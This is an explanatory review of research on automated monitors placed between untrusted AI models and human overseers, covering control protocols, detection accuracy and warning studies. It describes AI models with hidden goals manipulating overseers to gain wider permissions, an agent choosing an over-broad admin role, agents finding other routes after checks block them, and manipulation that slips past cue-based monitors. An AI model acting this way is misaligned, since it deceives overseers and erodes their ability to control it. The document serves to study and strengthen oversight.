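# Automated monitors between untrusted AI models and the people who oversee them

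## Why put a machine between an AI model and the people who oversee it?

An automated monitor is an AI system that reads and judges what another AI model writes. Software companies already use monitors to check the actions of AI agents, which are models that execute commands and change files on a person's behalf. More recently, researchers have begun trying to use monitors to protect overseers from manipulation by a model's messages. An overseer is the person who reads a model's output and decides what happens next. The arrangement is called a buffer when the monitor reads each message before or at the same time as the overseer.

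Suppose a company has an AI model that prepares its monthly accounts. The model can read the billing records but cannot change them. It recommends that the finance manager let it edit them too, because corrections take days and the quarter is about to close. The manager must then decide what the model is allowed to do, relying mainly on the model's own advice. If the model is honest, that advice is probably the best available, since nobody else sees where the work gets stuck. But a model working against the company could send exactly the same message to gain more access. With a buffer in place, a second model reads the recommendation before the manager does. It might block the message, cut it down to the bare request, or pass it on with a note that a narrower permission would be enough.

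In one scenario in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a participant set up a simple website with help from a coding assistant. In the hostile version, the assistant had a hidden goal of getting access to the participant's entire home directory, which holds a user's personal files. A second model followed the chat and could send the participant private notes. One note warned that the request "grants broad access to all your personal files", which a website project does not need. Models also overreach without hostile instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked its model Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

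### Why overseers are a target

An untrusted model is a capable model that might be working against the people who use it. Such a model has a reason to manipulate its overseer, who controls its permissions. If it persuades a manager to lift a restriction, the records show an ordinary approval. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of risks by Amazon researchers, lists this as "leadership manipulation", in which a model tailors its messages to decision-makers to win looser safety measures or wider permissions. A model could also target more than one person. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in lectures in November 2026 that an AI system working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against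 each other (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Overseers also tire. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its users to approve commands one at a time, and users approved 97% of the requests. Most of those commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how closely people were reading. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and included a clearly dangerous command among the requests in each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people in a test environment have less to lose than people working on their own code, so a careful owner may well do better. Attention also seems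 to depend on what the request looks like. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users turned down 39% of them. A written case for wider access resembles a plan more than a command prompt, so the finance manager might read it with some care, at least the first few times.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why sending more of a risky model's decisions to a person, the natural response, can backfire. Every request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention and makes reflexive approval a little more likely, so past some point, escalating more decisions makes a policy less safe. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems also erodes the skills that oversight requires. They add that AI systems give users almost no tools for the auditing and double-checking that guidelines repeatedly call for. Theirs is a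 position paper that relies on research into older kinds of automation, but the finance manager can easily confirm that the tools are missing.

Even a rested overseer may be unable to check a model's claims. Christiano gave the example of a model that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that no overseer can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything incomprehensible and lose much of the model's value. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives rough estimates of the problem's size, using four games in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. When the stronger system leads by 400 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system on which such a lead means odds of about ten to one, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds is 51.7% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. The games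 only loosely resemble oversight in a workplace, and the spread between their results suggests that success depends a good deal on the task.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A monitor that shields overseers from manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, because overseers still want the model's good arguments to reach them. Wachowiak and colleagues use the definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). A large Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses them too. Persuasion is the umbrella term for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist, and it is divided into two kinds.

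Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Akbulut and colleagues add that it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the reader scrutinizes it. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the reader's decision-making. It can bypass the reader's reasoning unnoticed, or stir up a feeling that the reader is aware of but that still overrides what they have concluded. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

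Sending the finance manager a list of the forty corrections that stalled last month, with dates, is rational persuasion. Telling the manager that their caution has kept the whole team working weekends is manipulation, even if it is true. Saying that the new permission will lapse at the end of the quarter, when it will not, is deception.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that this distinction is hard to sustain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same conversation. Definitions also differ on intention. Philosophers often describe manipulation as intentional and covert, and Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" getting around a person's reasoning. The 2024 definition of a manipulative output doesn't mention intention, only what the text is likely to do and by what means. That definition is more workable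 for a monitor, which has the text but can at best guess at its purpose. In practice, researchers look for manipulative cues, which are recognisable features of a text such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline, though how often a model uses them is an inconsistent predictor of whether it changes anyone's mind.

The definitions also describe how influence works, not whether its result is good. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which manipulation does by undermining a person's deliberation even when it fails, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person goes on to believe or do. Harmful outcomes can also occur without manipulation. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Similarly, an untrusted model could give the manager only true and relevant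 facts but lack or leave out the one that mattered. The manager could then make the wrong decision even if a monitor caught every manipulative cue.

### Three forms of buffer

The forms differ in what the overseer ends up reading.

A blocking monitor protects the overseer completely from any message it stops, but the overseer also loses whatever the message contained. If the alarm was false, that may be a legitimate argument. Even a correct block hides something useful, because a manipulative message is good evidence about the model that wrote it, and an overseer who never learns of it will go on trusting that model as before. A sensible design therefore reports its blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that blocks risky actions and sends the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another route. The system stops and brings in the human only after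 three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This spares the user many interruptions, but unless they go and look, they can miss up to two refusals in a row and quite a few more over a long session.

A monitor can instead rewrite or summarise the model's message, so that the overseer receives the request and the reasons without the flattery and the false deadline. Omissions are harder to notice in this case because a summary does not show what it left out, and the missing tone or odd emphasis may be what would have made an experienced manager suspicious. The monitor also writes what the overseer reads, so any slant it has reaches the overseer directly, in prose that looks neutral.

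An advisory monitor lets every message through and can only warn. Wachowiak and colleagues tested one such monitor, a "warden" that sees the whole conversation except the other model's private reasoning. After each message, it either stays silent or sends the user a risk level with two or three sentences of advice. The overseer loses no information, but still reads any manipulation in full, has more text to read, and must decide how far to believe the warning. Warnings can also mislead. In a hiring scenario, the warden told a participant that an honest assistant was "aiming to unseat your decision" when the assistant had raised doubts about the participant's preferred candidate, and raising such doubts is a large part of a good adviser's job.

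One product can combine these forms. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a second agent, Anthropic's check can block the handover, but when the results come back, it only attaches a warning and leaves the results in place.

### Where the idea came from

Having one model watch another is a practice that developed in AI control, a field that studies how to use models safely even if they are working against their users. The worry that the overseer is a weak point is older. In 2016 Christiano described a problem he called security amplification. He reasoned that human judgement fails badly on some inputs, whether through trickery, threats or unduly convincing arguments, and that a system that strives for human approval will tend to find those inputs. He proposed dividing each input among many people, or copies of a model that imitates a person, so that none of them ever sees the whole.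 Each would answer a small question about one small piece and pass the answer on.

The argument that this helps relies on a measure of how contrived a question is. For any harmless method of picking questions at random, let µ(Q) be the probability that it produces the question Q. Christiano defined the complexity of the question as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so strange and contrived questions score high. An attack on a reader ought to score high too. If the simplest text that can corrupt one person has complexity k*, and the group can split every question into pieces that all score below k*, then nobody in the group reads an attack.

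That requires the pieces to be simpler than the whole. "When did this happen?" is part of many larger questions, so a random process is likely to produce it. Christiano assumed that half the time the process picks a larger question and then one of its N parts. The probability of a part Q′ is then at least the summed probability of all the larger questions that contain it, divided by 2N. So a part is more probable, and therefore simpler, than the question it came from whenever that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With sixteen parts the threshold is 1/32, so each part must omit about five bits of information about the question it came from.

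Christiano was fairly comfortable that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would contain no attack on a careful reader, but uncomfortable at 10³⁰. In ordinary English, those figures correspond to passages of about ten and thirty-eight words. Limits this tight make work much harder. A group working under them would have to translate a sentence from French without any member reading the sentence, and would do it worse than one ordinary translator. Christiano later added that his particular method for splitting up the work cannot succeed on its own. He had also written from the start that the scheme could not directly protect an overseer from a model in training, because that overseer needs to be well informed. A buffer faces a milder version of the same tradeoff, since showing the overseer less of a message limits what could manipulate them but also leaves them less information to judge with.

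*Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposed training the reader instead of changing the message. The plan was to optimise AI systems to manipulate people, study the techniques they found, and learn to detect them. One benefit would be that people stop rewarding manipulation when they train models. With the warden, a second model does the detecting instead of the reader.

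### A weak monitor or an untrusted one

The monitor can be a trusted model, meaning one that its developers judge very unlikely to work against its users, usually because it is too weak to plan and conceal anything elaborate. That weakness may also cause it to miss what a more capable model is doing, and how much it misses has to be measured. A stronger monitor might notice more, but like the model it watches, it might be capable enough to work against its users. Such a monitor is called untrusted. For their study with human participants, Wachowiak and colleagues chose a weaker monitor, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the warden and the newer Gemini 3 Flash as the adversary. Anthropic's check uses one Claude model to watch others. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, so whether the monitor can be trusted is less of a concern than it would be against a model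 with goals of its own.

In Anthropic's design, the check reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent's own prose cannot talk it into a bad decision. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and found that the check did worse on its test of overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. A monitor for manipulation cannot avoid the risk of being persuaded in the same way, because it has to read the persuasive text in order to judge it.

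## Can a monitor recognise manipulation when it reads it?

A monitor for manipulation is typically a language model prompted with a list of cues to catch, each with a definition and a few examples. The model reports which cues a message contains or gives the message a score, and the designers choose the threshold score at which the monitor acts. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of manipulative messages that get through, but raises the false alarm rate, the share of harmless messages that are flagged. The designers measure both rates by comparing the monitor's verdicts with human labels for the same messages.

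Akbulut and colleagues built a monitor like this to measure how often a model manipulates, and ran it on finished conversations. After consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, they chose eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency or scarcity, false promises, pressure to conform, "othering" (blaming or disparaging an out-group), attempts to make readers doubt the people and institutions around them, and attempts to make readers doubt their own perception.

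A monitor that sees only the text should easily recognise manipulation in a message telling a finance manager that their caution has kept the team working weekends. A remark that the quarter is about to close is harder to judge. It is false urgency only if the deadline is invented or doesn't matter, and the monitor can't tell that from the message alone. A promise is false only if it is unlikely to come true, and under the researchers' definition an appeal to fear has to exaggerate a danger or make one up. The monitor has to guess at these too.

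The researchers checked their monitor on 499 model replies from 271 conversations, for which they collected 5,401 labels. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, it found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were right. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the monitor had flagged, the newer version matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people confirmed about 70% of its flags. Neither set is a good test of subtle manipulation, because the first was chosen to be clear and the second includes only replies that the earlier version had caught.

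False alarms are a bigger problem when manipulation is rare. The figures for the clear examples imply that the monitor wrongly flagged between 4% and 5% of the harmless ones. Suppose a monitor with the same accuracy reads a thousand messages, one of which is manipulative. It will probably catch that one, but it will also flag about 46 harmless messages, so each alert has roughly a one in fifty chance of being real. If one message in ten is manipulative, about 70% of the alerts are real. It is hard to know in advance how common manipulation will be in an untrusted model's messages.

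### Cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a model that uses more manipulative cues also changes more minds. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations, and not to deceive or invent misinformation in the other half.

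Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake extra bonus money on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could give up bonus money for a trial. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements.

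The researchers ran the monitor only on the policy conversations, the only ones on which they had validated it. It found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt. The table gives the share of participants whose beliefs moved, calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" means someone who started out opposed crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Became firmer" means someone who started out neutral or in favour moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

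| Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In the policy experiments, the manipulating model used more than three times as many cues as the other model but was barely more persuasive. About 40% of participants signed the petition after talking to the manipulating model and 39% after talking to the other, and just under 15% donated in both cases. None of the four differences was statistically significant. Participants didn't seem to notice much. They rated the manipulating model 3.5 out of 5 for giving a balanced and objective perspective and the other 3.7, although both had argued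 for one side throughout.

The instruction to manipulate made a difference in some of the other experiments. Three of the twelve comparisons across the three domains were significant, one in finance and two in health, and in each the manipulating model influenced more people. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear that the cues were responsible. Participants found the health model repetitive and not very helpful, particularly when it had only the covert goal, so the extra instructions may have worked just by making it livelier.

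Participants' beliefs changed less in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those that contained othering or attempts to make participants doubt their environment. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. A model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, which would produce the same pattern even if such appeals worked.

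The policy result is the most troubling one for a monitor used as a buffer. Blocking every flagged reply would still have let through more than 90% of what the covert-goal model wrote, and that model changed nearly as many minds as the one that used cues freely. A monitor can therefore filter out the recognisable signs of manipulation without stopping the influence.

A monitor that flags manipulative cues might still be useful as a tripwire, because a flag can be a good reason to investigate the model even if the flagged sentence had no effect on the reader. If cues fell independently across replies, a model that used them in 30.3% of replies would show at least one in about five in six conversations of five replies, and a model that used them in 8.8% of replies would show at least one in more than a third. Cues probably cluster, which would lower both figures.

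### Influence through facts

If cues did little in the policy conversations, the influence most likely came from information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some established techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation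 in persuasive effect.

The link was even closer in a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), which compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models were more persuasive, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the count fell to about 12 and the lead over coached debaters disappeared. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. That figure describes differences between groups, and would be much lower for single conversations. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a manager may grant a permission the same afternoon, before the effect has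 faded.

A monitor should let through a list of true and relevant facts, because that is rational persuasion. However, the models' facts were not all true. In the 2025 study, 81% of claims were accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to supply information. Falsehood did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since a model told to fabricate information did no better than one told to provide it. It didn't put people off either. In the follow-up, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied.

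This suggests having the monitor check facts instead, which models do fairly well. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of claims in the 2025 study, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But those claims were about British politics, and a reader could look most of them up. To check whether forty corrections really stalled last month, the monitor would need permission to read the company's own records. Fact-checking also doesn't catch omissions.

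A monitor that rewrites messages could instead limit the number of claims in each one. Judging by the follow-up, this would probably make manipulative messages less persuasive, but it would weaken honest advice just as much.

### Predicting the effect

Researchers have built many datasets for training and testing manipulation detectors, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists several. MentalManip takes its dialogue from films, MultiManip from reality television and LegalCon from courtroom transcripts. ChatbotManip consists of 553 conversations generated by language models. Others cover memes, or tweets that distort news articles. The labels in these datasets mark what is manipulative in the text but don't record whether anyone's mind changed.

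Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rate a related belief before and after. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. The researchers scored every conversation with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no detectable relation to how far beliefs moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of only 0.14. Shen and colleagues note that the detectors may still be good at classifying language, which is what they were built for.

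They also asked models directly to predict how far each person's belief would move. Four models' predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change, clearly better than chance. But the predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points, and since the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, always guessing the average change would have done about as well. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made little difference.

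The task would be harder for a monitor that reads each message before the overseer does, because it would have no reply to go on. The models in this test read whole conversations, including the person's replies, and knew the person's starting belief. A large predicted effect also doesn't prove manipulation, because an excellent argument should have one too. At best, such predictions could help decide which messages a second person should read. GPT-4o predicted best, at 0.54, when the persuader had a harmful incentive and personal information about its target. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies are easier to recognise, so predictions may be worse if an untrusted model has reason to be subtle.

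### How far two readers agree

All of these checks depend on human labels, and people disagree a lot about manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) encountered this problem while building DISARM, an interface that tells people during a chat which manipulative tactic the chatbot has just used and what hidden incentive it may serve. They piloted a classifier to infer both from the text. Two of the authors independently labelled 100 replies, and the team compared their labels with each other and with a language model's.

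The measure they used, kappa (κ), is the standard way to express agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two people each flag 20 messages out of 100, and 10 of these are the same messages. They agree on 80 messages, the 10 that both flagged and the 70 that neither did. Two people flagging 20 messages each at random would agree on about 68, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If only 5 of the flagged messages were the same, the two people would still agree on 70 messages, but κ would drop to 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.60 count as substantial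 agreement and values above 0.80 as almost perfect.

The two authors agreed with each other at a κ of between 0.352 and 0.486, similar to the pair with 10 flags in common. The language model agreed with them at a κ of between 0.010 and 0.106, similar to the pair with 5. Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier. For their main experiment, in which warnings greatly reduced the chatbot's influence, they took the labels from a plan the chatbot had to write before each reply. An overseer of an untrusted model can't count on having such a plan, or on the model having written it honestly.

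A pilot with 100 replies and one classifier is weak evidence, and a better prompt or a purpose-built model might well improve the results. The task was also demanding, since the chatbot drew on 17 tactics and five incentives. The disagreement between the two authors is a harder problem to solve, because they knew the scheme as well as anyone. If they often couldn't agree on what a reply contained, a monitor has no firm standard to meet.

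Other studies have had similar trouble. Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a few of their hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.15 between the experts and the monitor, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the monitor is closer to expert opinion than laypeople are, which may be right, but 0.15 is still not far from chance. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative dialogue, reports a correlation of 0.459 between a model's scores and people's over 1,680 dialogues, and calls this strong evidence that the two are consistent. With that many dialogues the correlation is certainly real, but the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variance.

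*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents trying to influence one another, had 247 people review a scoring model's labels. They rejected around a third of the manipulation labels, compared with about a fifth for most other techniques. The scoring model tended to count the mere reframing of a finding as manipulation, and a monitor that did the same would flag a good deal of ordinary office argument. The reviewers saw only cases the model had already labelled, so their rejections show its false alarms but not the manipulation it missed.

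### Looking for the goal instead of the tactic

A monitor can be given the reader's goals, so perhaps it should check whether the advice serves them instead of looking for manipulative tactics. It wouldn't then have to decide whether a sentence is an appeal to guilt. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warning about the home directory came from comparing the request with what the project needed. Their warden more than halved the success rate of an adversary with a hidden goal, so it must have been recognising something useful.

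The approach seems most promising for requests with a natural limit, such as requests for permissions. If a model asks for editing rights over all billing records to make forty corrections, the monitor can compare the request with the task and detect the excess without working out the model's motive.

Manipulation is harder to recognise in general advice. Someone who asks whether to start investing may hear "yes" from both an honest adviser and one that earns a commission. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for brand bias, among other things, and defines it as disproportionately favouring particular products. A single recommendation can hardly be disproportionate, so the bias may show up only across many conversations. Flattery is hard to recognise for a different reason, which is that agreeing with readers looks a lot like serving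 their wishes. In the same researchers' experiment, participants flagged only 4% of the flattering or overly agreeable turns, but followed the steered recommendation 77% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five patterns tested.

Some direct evidence also counts against the idea that goals are easier to detect. The DISARM pilot's low agreement figures cover hidden incentives as well as tactics. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested detection of ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial promotion, political slant and deliberate vagueness. The test was designed to be easy, with two small models expressing the intentions openly in single replies, and half of the test cases containing one.

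Conventional classifiers did badly when an intention appeared in a new context. For several of the ten kinds of intention, their F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell below 0.15. They also flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones. Language models prompted as monitors could score well in controlled tests, but failed under more realistic conditions, where hidden intentions are rare and nobody knows beforehand which kind to look for. Using larger models, or models that reason before answering, did not solve this problem. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that unless the false alarm rate is tiny, auditors will either be overwhelmed by false alarms or miss the rare cases that matter.

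This doesn't quite refute the proposal, because the basic version of the test told the monitor what intention to look for. It didn't give the monitor a statement of what the user wants to compare with the advice. A proper test would supply that statement and vary how complete it is, since a hidden goal can fit a stated interest. The finance manager does want faster corrections, for example, and wider access would speed them up. A long conversation may also change what users say they want, so a monitor that takes their interests from the conversation could measure the advice against a standard that the model helped to shape.

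Access to evidence beyond the message may matter more than whether the monitor looks for tactics or goals. For *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark of how people withhold or distort information in conversation, two people labelled examples with the full supporting evidence in front of them and reached a κ of 0.782. The DISARM pilot's κ was 0.352 to 0.486, but it used different material and categories, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that people agree more about whether someone is hiding something when they can see what there was to hide. For the finance manager, that would mean giving the monitor access to the billing log and a note of what the manager wants from the model, written before the model had a chance to argue about it.

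## Does a monitor's warning protect the person who reads it?

A monitor that misjudges many individual messages could still help people make better decisions. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with 120 people from an online panel. Each participant made four decisions and discussed each with an AI adviser for nine to eleven turns. The adviser was an adversary with a hidden goal in two conversations, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. One group also received private notes from the warden, the advisory monitor described earlier, and the other group had no monitor.

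Without the warden, 65.4% of the decisions in hostile conversations went the adversary's way. With it, 30.4% did. The effect varied between the four decisions:

| Decision | What the adversary pushed for | Fall in its success with the warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee, though another fund was better | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the whole home directory for a simple website | 39 points |
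| Board pitch | A bold plan, though the data favoured a safer one | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points (not significant) |

Each decision came up in about 60 hostile conversations, roughly 30 with the warden and 30 without, so the individual figures are imprecise. In hiring, the p-value was just under 0.10, even with a one-sided test in the direction the researchers had predicted. This doesn't establish that the warden helped or that it failed. Without a warden, the adversary did about as well in hiring as in the other decisions, so the difference seems to lie in the warnings. This is likely because the warden had more objective facts to check in the other decisions. For example, anyone can calculate which fund pays more on average, but choosing between two candidates takes judgement.

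No group made these decisions without an adviser. Some of the 30.4% might therefore have picked the bold plan or the weaker candidate anyway, so there is no way to tell how much of that figure resulted from manipulation.

### One conversation about a fund

In the investment scenario, participants tried to get the highest return by choosing among three simulated funds with different payoff probabilities and broker's fees. The natural way to compare the funds is by expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

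One participant calculated the funds' expected values, settled on a fund called Anchor, and told the broker why. The adversarial broker kept recommending a fund called Harbor, playing down expected value and emphasizing Harbor's worst and best outcomes. In a private note, the warden then told the participant that the broker was "persistently pushing for the Harbor fund" despite mathematically sound reasons against it, and was trying to change the terms of the decision. The warden advised the participant to "stick to your calculations on Expected Value".

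Wachowiak and colleagues published this warning as an example but didn't report which fund the participant finally chose.

The note contained no new information about the funds. The participant had already done the arithmetic, and the warden supported their conclusion while the broker was weakening their resolve. A participant who hadn't done the arithmetic would probably have accepted the note on trust. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although few had used anything similar.

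The note also went well beyond a warning by telling the participant which consideration should decide the matter. The experiment can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of an alert or of having a second voice in the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues raise this limitation, and their simulations suggest that the content of the advice matters.

### What the warnings cost when the adviser was honest

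The honest conversations were a check on whether the warden merely made people contrary, which would have hurt honest advisers as much as adversaries. Success in these conversations meant that the participant made the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate. The warden reduced success by an average of 8.6 points, about a quarter of the reduction for adversaries, so it distinguished honest advisers from adversaries to a useful degree.

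The warden still made some odd mistakes. In another investment conversation, an honest broker recommended Anchor, the fund the warden had defended against Harbor. The warden told the participant that the broker's leading question "is designed to guide your response". Some participants with honest brokers were already worried about the worst case. The warden reinforced that worry and treated the broker's interest in expected returns as possible manipulation. It had done the opposite when an adversary talked about floors.

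The warden's instructions help to explain this. It was told to step in when it saw manipulation tactics such as guilt or false urgency, suspicious claims, attempts to get round procedures, pressure that escalated after resistance, or a person "being swayed inappropriately". Most of these are surface features that an honest conversation can share. In hiring, an honest consultant who raises doubts about the participant's favourite looks just like an adversary arguing against the stronger candidate. To tell them apart, the warden would have to work out which candidate was better, which it wasn't instructed to do. It was instructed to stay silent when its concerns were speculative, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent false alarms.

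The 8.6-point average also covers quite different cases. The harm was clearest in hiring and investment. In the file access scenario, the warden objected when an honest assistant asked to read a whole website folder to find an illustration and a text file. Participants then tended to offer something narrower, such as uploading the files or pasting in the text. This counts against the warden in the study, but a security officer would probably approve. In the board pitch scenario, participants with an honest adviser made the better choice more often when they had the warden.

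With around 120 honest conversations on each side, the margin of error is roughly ten points, so the true average loss could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often the adviser is hostile and how much is at stake. Let h be the share of conversations in which the adviser is hostile, and suppose a manipulated decision does k times as much damage as a good recommendation lost to a false alarm. Then the warden does more good than harm when

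35.0 × k × h > 8.6 × (1 − h).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the warden is worth having only if h is above about 20%. If manipulation is ten times worse, the threshold falls to 2.4%, and if it is a hundred times worse, to 0.25%. A finance manager who wrongly refuses access to the billing records loses a few days on each correction, but one who wrongly grants it to a hostile model could lose control of the accounts. A warden with these error rates could be worth having for that kind of decision even if hostile models are rare, but probably not for choosing a restaurant. These thresholds assume that people would keep heeding the warnings at the same rate, which is doubtful if nearly all the warnings turn out to be false.

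### Warnings when detection is perfect

Smith and colleagues instead removed the problem of detection. Their 488 participants, all in the US, each picked a topic on which they had no firm opinion and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. The researchers' interface, DISARM, took its labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which committed it to at most one tactic and one incentive.

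Participants in the warned group first saw DISARM after the chatbot's third reply. A notice in the middle of the screen stated that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, and an explanation of how it might work on them and what incentive it might serve. The interface never recommended a decision or suggested what to write back.

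Much of this design came from twelve interviews about an earlier version. The interviewees had mostly ignored a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat. They also saw little point in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot's manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to raise their rating. The rating rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, which is 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points. Individuals varied a lot. Given the spread that Smith and colleagues report, a randomly chosen person from the warned group would have moved less than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 64% of the time. Some of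 the remaining 3.3 points may have come from the three replies that participants read before the first notice.

The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot more than what they planned to do. On a scale from 1 to 7, its rating for being ethical fell from 4.59 to 2.81, while participants' intention to act on at least some of its advice fell from 4.24 to 3.23. The effect on intentions was substantial, but an overseer who considers a model untrustworthy might still act on its advice.

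When the researchers told everyone at the end what the chatbot had been doing, the unwarned group's intention to act on the advice dropped to 3.63, still higher than the warned group's had been before this explanation. Explaining everything afterwards was apparently less effective than showing a short label at the time. This matters for a company that plans to review its model's messages once a month, after the manager has already acted on them.

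People also rarely confronted the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the warned group. Participants carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of the messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Each participant sent about eight messages, and the first few came before any warning, so the share of messages that carried on after a warning was probably lower than 40.5%. Participants who carried on more often also moved further towards the chatbot's goal, but they may have found its advice convincing to begin with.

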